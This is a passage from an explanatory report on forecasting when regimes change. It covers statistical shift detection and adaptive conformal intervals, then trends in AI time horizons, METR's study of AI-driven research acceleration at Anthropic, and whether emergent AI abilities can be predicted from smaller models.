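Rabanser and colleagues tested a shift-detection method on images they had rotated, blurred with noise or otherwise altered. The method detected 47% of shifts from 100 new images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. Label shift, which they created by removing some or all images of one class, was among the hardest to detect. The method detected it 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% with 10,000.

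The number of images determines how large a gap counts as significant. With 10,000 old images, the gap must be about 17 percentage points to be significant if there are 100 new images, but only 2.4 points if there are 10,000. A large sample can therefore set off an alarm for a harmless shift. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another dataset, photographs of objects from new angles set off the alarm, although the classifier recognised them as well as before.

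One way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones is to train a second classifier to distinguish new images from old ones, then check the original classifier's answers on the images that the second is most certain are new. This requires correct labels for only those images, a small fraction of the number needed for a full check.

Monitors that use only inputs can also miss large changes. Cerqueira and colleagues tested one such monitor, ABCD(X), which had an F1 score of 0.98 when they suddenly reordered the data's features. It scored zero when they swapped labels, which no input-only monitor could have detected. But it also scored zero when they made one class rarer, and 0.02 when they removed every case in which one feature was above its median. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the failure on the rarer class to the missing labels. However, making a class rarer normally changes the mix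 of inputs too, so a better input-only monitor could have detected it.

If label shift is the only change, a classifier's outputs can also show how large the shift is. The clinic calculated its new base rate as (share of alarms − f)/(h − f), where h is the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. Lipton and colleagues extend this method to any number of classes. On old data with known outcomes, they measure how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. They then count its answers on the new data and solve linear equations for the class frequencies that would produce those counts.

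The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the equations have a unique solution, but a weak classifier gives a less precise estimate. An error of one percentage point in the share of alarms changes the estimated base rate by 1.2 points when h = 0.90 and f = 0.05, and by 10 points when h = 0.55 and f = 0.45.

This method's estimates reveal a wrong assumption only when they are impossible, such as a clearly negative base rate. In the earlier example of a new strain, the clinic's estimate was a plausible 15% when the true base rate was 20%.

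### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

A monitor without outcome data can use only the model's inputs and its outputs, which are calculated from those inputs. If the inputs stay the same while their relation to the outcome changes, the monitor's readings stay the same too. More data of the same kind or better statistics cannot help. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test on loan data that changed only which borrowers defaulted. Every measure of drift was identical to its baseline in all ten monitoring periods.

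Even when the inputs change, they are not enough to determine how accurate an indicator now is. In the earlier example of falling alarms, the thermometer is now wrong for 5.1% of visitors under label shift but only 3.5% under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues conclude from their theorem that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift.

"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" proposes a method that often works for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases, called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of old held-out cases. The method finds the confidence level below which 10% of those cases fall, to match the error rate. If 25% of new cases fall below the same level, the estimated accuracy is 75%. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as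 accurate as those of earlier methods. The method relies on the classifier becoming less confident as it becomes less accurate. If all the labels flip while the inputs stay the same, the classifier's confidence does not change and the estimate remains 90%.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to identify harmful shifts, and reports good results on hospital data. The method has a similar weakness, because models that have all learned the same outdated relationship may agree and still be wrong.

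Detecting a change in the relation requires collecting outcomes, but a small random sample may be enough. If accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%, a sample of 50 cases will contain about 35 correct answers instead of 45, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce. Rare events require a much larger sample. At a base rate of 1%, the clinic would have to test about 5,000 random visitors to find 50 with the infection.

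### Reweighting and refitting

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on drift detectors mostly assumes an alarm should lead to retraining. But the right response depends on what has changed.

Under covariate or label shift, the old cases are still valid examples but occur in the wrong proportions. Developers can refit the model with the weights described earlier for covariate shift, or with the corresponding ratio of P(y) for label shift. For example, if pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% of chest X-rays, each old pneumonia image gets a weight of 50. A training set of 10,000 images would contain only about ten such images, so a peculiarity in one could noticeably distort the new model.

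Under concept shift, these weights don't help, because the old cases show a relation that no longer holds. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) presents a monitor that distinguishes the two situations. It trains one classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs, and another that is also given the outcomes. If the first can tell them apart, the inputs have changed. If the second does better than the first, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. When the old and new inputs barely overlap, the monitor reports that the relations can't be compared.

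In one of Oda's simulations, retraining after a concept shift raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. Retraining after a covariate shift used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. The monitor identified the kind of shift correctly every time and gave no false alarms in 40 runs, though with so few runs the true false alarm rate could be as high as 9%. It also needs timely outcomes, because it detected concept shift after 1,300 cases when outcomes arrived immediately but after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late.

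Developers who refit a model on recent data must decide how far back to go. Suppose a forecaster estimates an average from readings with a variance of 1, and ten periods ago the true average rose by 1. The last 10 readings all come from the new regime and give a mean squared error of 0.1. Of the last 40 readings, three quarters come from the old regime, so the estimate is 0.75 too low on average and its mean squared error is 0.59. If nothing had changed, the longer window would have had an error of only 0.025.

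In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) question whether drift detectors are worth using. They argue that it is often infeasible to check whether an alarm was correct on real data, because the true dates of the changes are unknown. On 11 data streams, they also compared detectors with retraining on a fixed schedule. For the scheduled approach, they used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and trained one only on recent cases and another on all cases so far.

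When all models updated on the same schedule, the better of these two forests beat both of the more elaborate adaptive models, one of which had built-in drift detectors, on every stream. The forest that kept all the data did better on eight streams, and the one that used only recent cases did better on three, including both streams of insect recordings, which are known to contain drift. Retraining on a schedule therefore removes the need for an alarm, but developers still have to choose how much old data to keep, and they need a steady supply of outcomes.

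### Adaptive conformal prediction

A forecaster can also keep the model unchanged and widen its margin of error when it starts to fail. Conformal prediction turns any forecast into an interval. In a simple version, the forecaster finds the size that 90% of the model's errors on held-out past cases do not exceed. The interval is the new forecast plus or minus that size. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it has a 90% chance of containing the true value. This assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order, and a change of regime breaks that assumption.

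Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, for example 10%, and α(t) the miss rate that the forecaster uses to set the interval at time t. The update rule is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

where err(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it did not. Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005. Each miss then lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel out one miss, so α(t) stays level in the long run only if the intervals miss 10% of the time.

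The rule keeps α(t) within narrow limits. If it falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and the next outcome must be a success. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and the next outcome must be a miss. Since α(t) is the starting value plus γ times the difference between the allowed and actual number of misses, that difference must stay limited too. After T periods,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

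This bound holds for any data, even if the regime changes constantly. But if α(t) starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 periods to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) gives a tighter limit on excess misses. With these settings, the number of misses can never exceed 10% of the periods by more than 21.

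Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. With a fixed α, the intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90%, averaged over two-year windows. The review *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also found that, in simulations with an abrupt shift, the standard method fell short of its target coverage and the adaptive one reached it.

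Good average coverage can hide failures at the worst times. In two years of about 500 trading days, a 90% target allows 50 misses, and they could all fall on the 50 most turbulent days. If every true value suddenly starts to fall outside its interval, α(t) drops from 0.1 by 0.0045 a day, so there can be 23 misses in a row before the interval becomes infinite. An infinite interval always counts as a success, even though it is useless. With γ = 0.05 there would be only three misses, but interval widths would fluctuate much more in quiet times.

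The rule also gives no protection against the first extreme event, because it widens the interval only after a miss. Fang proves that, without assumptions about the shift, no method with finite intervals can limit the risk of a miss for every interval. The forecaster has to set the interval before the outcome is known, and a sudden change can move the outcome far outside it. Fang's method limits the average probability of a miss, and a single failure hardly changes that average over several months. This is useful for forecasts of electricity demand, where new outcomes arrive every day and one miss usually does little harm. With a banking crisis or the collapse of an ocean current, the first miss may be the event people wanted to be warned about.

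## Do trends in AI capability hold when the way AI is developed changes?

Forecasters of AI progress find out whether they were right much sooner than forecasters of recessions, because companies keep releasing new models that outsiders can test. But the way companies build these models has also changed. For years most progress came from training larger models on more data. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model". It had learned to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and gets a reward for good ones. By 2026 AI companies were also using their own models for much of their research. Either change could start a new regime in which the old trend no longer holds.

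The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where there are no reliable human times, METR uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

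probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. These values fit the curve with β = 1, which gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on it does not address reliability. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends, but measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

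A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% for each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first tested it. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

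### Three trends from one record

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its estimates using more tasks. The doubling time for the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The longest estimated horizon was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Extending each trend by a year from that point gives the following forecasts.

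| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

Reasoning models are a good reason to use a shorter window. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several curves by how well each predicts held-out data. Three of its four measures, including METR's horizon, show strong evidence of a speed-up. Two lines describe each of these three best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep.

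A short window has drawbacks too, because it contains few models and may capture a burst of growth that can't last. For example, if a company raises the share of its computing power that goes to reinforcement learning from 1% to 10%, another tenfold increase would take all of its computing power. After that, growth has to come from more computing power or better methods.

The middle forecast was closest to what happened by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the forecast of 37 hours was almost exactly right.

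This was partly luck, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The middle trend gives 20 hours if it starts from the bottom of that interval and 84 hours if it starts from the top. Even the slowest trend gives 44 hours if it starts from the top, so the new figure alone cannot rule out that trend.

The trend that METR first published did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, so three doublings over the next 21 months would have brought the best models to only eight hours by November 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's original report also mentioned a possible faster trend, with doublings every three to five months since 2024. That estimate was based on only six models, but it would have given a range of 18 to 128 hours, which is wide but contains the outcome.

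Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In February METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 and found a horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5. In early March Cotra wrote that her forecast had been much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

The latest published figure is between her two forecasts, with a month of the year left. Her first forecast was close to what the seven-month trend would give. Her second is roughly what you get by extending the February reading of 12 hours at the fast pace, which gives more than 150 hours by the end of December with a doubling time of 89 days, or about 70 hours with one of 131 days. Like intercept correction, this calculation treats the whole surprise in the February reading as lasting, although the interval around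 that reading ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### When the instrument changes

In January 2026, METR revised its estimates and its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The new set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so estimated yearly growth rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

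None of the models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different quantity. It considers the new set better overall, but if a forecaster compared an old estimate for GPT-4 with a new one for GPT-5, part of the increase would be due to the change in tasks.

METR's measurements are least reliable for long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical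 artefact. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued on tasks with answers that a program can check.

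The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics, so we would expect this difference if the recent speed-up came largely from reinforcement learning. A trend fitted only to checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well models can do the rest of a researcher's job.

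Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace much human work. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because they involve no other people or agents and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

How much the second problem matters to a forecast depends on the pattern of errors. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be half its published value, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors only in the long tasks would change the doubling time. Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours in a year takes 2.9 doublings, or one every 126 days. If the tasks labelled as 40 hours really took people 20, there would be only 1.9 doublings, or one every 191 days.

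### The study of Anthropic

In August 2026 METR began an investigation inside Anthropic into whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR published the findings in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rather than time horizons. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered some of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's result that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

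Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and that its judgement applied to well-specified tasks.

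METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Researchers at Anthropic mainly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

Whether AI caused the acceleration is harder to check than the acceleration itself. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for AI progress as a whole. The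 overall figure is lower because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, larger training runs and data.

METR's figures suggest a much larger effect. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI speeding up the development of better AI.) The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, however, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This can be true even if METR is right about training, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

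Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks.

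Anthropic uses the pace of research as a warning indicator, with a threshold meant to signal danger early. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how the company had applied it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thought a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed as well. An early warning loses much of its value if people can establish only months later that it should have been given. That delay is hard to avoid when the indicator is a growth rate, because estimating one takes several new models.

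### A steeper slope, one jump or a slow start

A factor of 1.9 compares two fitted lines, and different histories can produce it. Anthropic's progress may have become steadily faster, or it may have jumped once, when the company developed Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast.

The jump at Mythos was large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts it, depending on the calculation, at half a year of normal progress or more within two months. A jump like this can make a fitted line much steeper even if the pace before and after it is the same. Suppose a company makes one month of normal progress every month for a year, and halfway through it also gains an extra J months at once. If its models are spread evenly over the year, a straight line fitted to them has a slope of

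1 + 1.5 × J/12

With J = 7.2, the slope is 1.9, the same as METR's central estimate. Mythos Preview came out about halfway between October 2025 and October 2026, and the estimated size of its jump is close to 7.2. So a single jump could account for the whole 1.9.

If the slope has changed, the next twelve months will bring about as much progress as 23 months did at the old rate. If there was only a jump, they will bring 12 months' worth, starting from a higher level.

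Models released after the jump should show which reading is right. Mowshowitz considers the single-jump reading defensible for public models, but not once unreleased models are included. METR had data on three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Their capabilities continued to rise faster than the old trend, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic had previously published, to 1.9 times. This is the best evidence for a steeper slope, but it covers only three models from one company over a few months. Another year of models would help far more than a better test for a break in the trend.

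The causes of the jump also matter, because METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos and reported that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* names increased training compute as another likely factor. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Plausibly, then, ordinary research and larger training runs produced the jump, and the resulting models sped up the work on their successors. In that case there was both a jump and a change of slope, as Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived.

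Anthropic's slow start is harder to dismiss. According to the German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says its estimate could be too high because of factors that made Anthropic's growth rate unusually low between 2023 and 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for this gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

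A modest error in the estimate of Anthropic's earlier pace would greatly change the measured acceleration. If the true pace was 36% higher than the estimate based on scores, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4. Part of the acceleration may also have come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which it could do only once.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar problem with another indicator, the revenue of AI companies. Anthropic's revenue has tended to grow about tenfold a year, faster than OpenAI's. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the growth rate of the total moves toward tenfold, even if neither company grows faster than before. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace when there is little market share left to take.

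METR's figure could also be too low. Some growth rates had increased again shortly before the study ended, and AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. More automation could speed up research further. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. If AI now contributes to AI progress, even a correctly measured slope may soon change.

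Several forecasters shortened their timelines after reading the report. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he asks whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He thinks earlier statements from the companies should already have changed their forecasts.

### Benchmarks and work inside companies

All of these estimates come from benchmarks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam accepts that the charts may be right about the tests, but objects to using the charts to predict when AI will be able to take over AI research.

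Naam relies on data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI agents. At OpenAI, agents reached 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, even after an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. For comparison, Naam made a forecast from benchmarks, using the rule that a five-point rise in the ECI goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. The forecast was almost nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the reported figure, and 41 times the reported figure for Google.

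METR had warned about part of this gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people it times know little about the project beforehand. Someone who works on a project every day may need much less time for the same task, by some estimates only a tenth. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic test does. Naam acknowledges these points but thinks a 33-fold gap is too large for them to explain.

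If both horizons grew at the same pace, the gap between them would only delay a forecast. With one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 18 months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of longer tasks. Fitting the curve from METR's method to the middle of each group gives a rough estimate of the horizons.

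| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly moved, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest measurements, but faster than the trend METR published in 2025. The two horizons grew at different rates because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% values are much less certain because they lie far outside the two groups of tasks.

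Which horizon matters depends on how people use the agents. If nobody will check the work, the 80% horizon or an even stricter one matters. But a researcher who can quickly recognise a bad result may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. One reply to Naam is that AI can accelerate a company's research by assisting people, even while the company's agents still fail at most long tasks on their own. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic mainly in this way.

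No single time horizon describes this work well. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running models. A company that gives its agents more monitoring work will see their average success rate rise even if the agents have not improved. The success rate can also understate progress, because researchers hand over harder problems as agents get better, including harder problems of the same length.

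## Can the sudden appearance of an AI ability be forecast from weaker models?

Time horizons and capability indices average over many tasks, but a developer worried about one dangerous ability needs to know when that ability will appear. On many individual tasks, language models have gone from guessing to competence with little gradual improvement.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and then its scores rose sharply. For LaMDA, a Google model, the same jump came at 68 billion.

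One forecast based on a weaker model went wrong. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without any major change of design.

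### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right independently with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. The model then succeeds with probability p^10, which is 3%, 35% and 82% for p = 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98. Modest improvement at each step therefore takes the model from almost always failing the task to usually completing it.

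Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that p depends on the number of parameters N as

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a constant and α is negative. Each tenfold increase in size then multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If that factor is one half, a series of models might look like this.

| Relative size | Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.08% |
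| 10 | 0.70 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 80% |

A forecaster who knows the step scores of the two smallest models can calculate the rest of the table. Task scores alone are much less useful, because on a test of 100 questions the smallest model would score zero more than nine times out of ten, making it indistinguishable from a model with no ability.

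Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models got a few answers completely right.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. This share is limited evidence that the metrics produced the apparent jumps, because it also depends on how many tasks used them. The paper tested this more directly by rescoring LaMDA on tasks where it had shown a jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

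The arithmetic explains how a smooth improvement can look abrupt, but not why p rises or how fast it will rise in the next model. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that the steps are not independent. If mistakes cluster so completely that a model gets either every step right or every step wrong, p = 0.9 gives a success rate of 90% instead of 35%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much errors cluster as well as how common they are.

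Some jumps also persist when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. Like accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score started to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain value. These results pass the first check that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends for any claimed jump, which is to try other metrics. The paper also recommends trying other prompts and subsets of the test, and examining the mechanism inside the model.

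Whether an ability appears can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values, among other things. On addition problems with longer numbers than those in training, the results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous metric. A forecaster may therefore only be able to estimate the probability that a particular training run will produce the ability, and companies usually train their largest models only once.

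*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows steady progress. For forecasting, that label matters less than whether anyone found the finer metric before the all-or-nothing score jumped. The all-or-nothing score may also be the one people care about, since a break-in to a computer network, for example, either succeeds or fails.

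### Forecasts for single tasks

Pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and developers routinely extrapolate it, hoping that it also predicts performance on a given task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved along a simple, predictable curve. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend. Lourie and colleagues classified the curves after seeing all the results, so the 39% is not the success rate of actual forecasts.

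They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On three of them, the trend looked different in the two set-ups. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set-up but improved steadily in the other, although the groups trained on some of the same data. The set-ups differed in the number of answer choices, among other details. On the BoolQ test, one group's models showed no trend because they covered too narrow a range of losses.

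*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise describes the record for single tasks as mixed, but it reports that models with the same pretraining loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and architecture, as long as the pretraining data is the same. Changing the data is a concept shift in this report's terms, because the same loss can then go with a different level of ability.

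None of this helps much if every existing model is still guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information out of such models. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, lets a weaker model do the task than prompting alone does. Their method has three steps:

1. Take saved copies from the training of a small model that cannot yet do the task.
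2. Fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples, and estimate the pretraining loss at which the ability appears for each number.
3. Fit a curve to these losses and extend it down to the handful of examples that would go in a prompt.

The curve is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are fitted constants.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using only copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked it against models from the same family with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. (A nat is the unit of loss.)

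An error of 0.1 nats can still mean a large error in the forecast model size. In a separate experiment, the team forecast when Llama 2 models would start to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was about 0.15 nats short of that point, and the team converted this gap to a required size of about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of two or three in model size. Checking the forecast would take a larger model trained on the same data.

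To test how early the method works, they left out the later copies of the small model. On MMLU, they could still predict the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than it required, but on CommonsenseQA only 1.9 times less. If a developer's training runs grow fourfold each year, this gives about six months to a year of warning. On the mathematics problems, one forecast failed although an earlier and a later one had succeeded. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but on tasks that the smaller models could already partly do.

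The four main tests used a single family of models, which differed mainly in size and amount of training. Snell and colleagues also tried a second version of the family, trained on different data. After refitting the curve to small models trained on the new data, they correctly predicted that this version would reach the MMLU ability at an earlier stage. They warn that the method may not work for models with a different architecture or models that learn from another model's outputs.

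### Hidden progress before a jump

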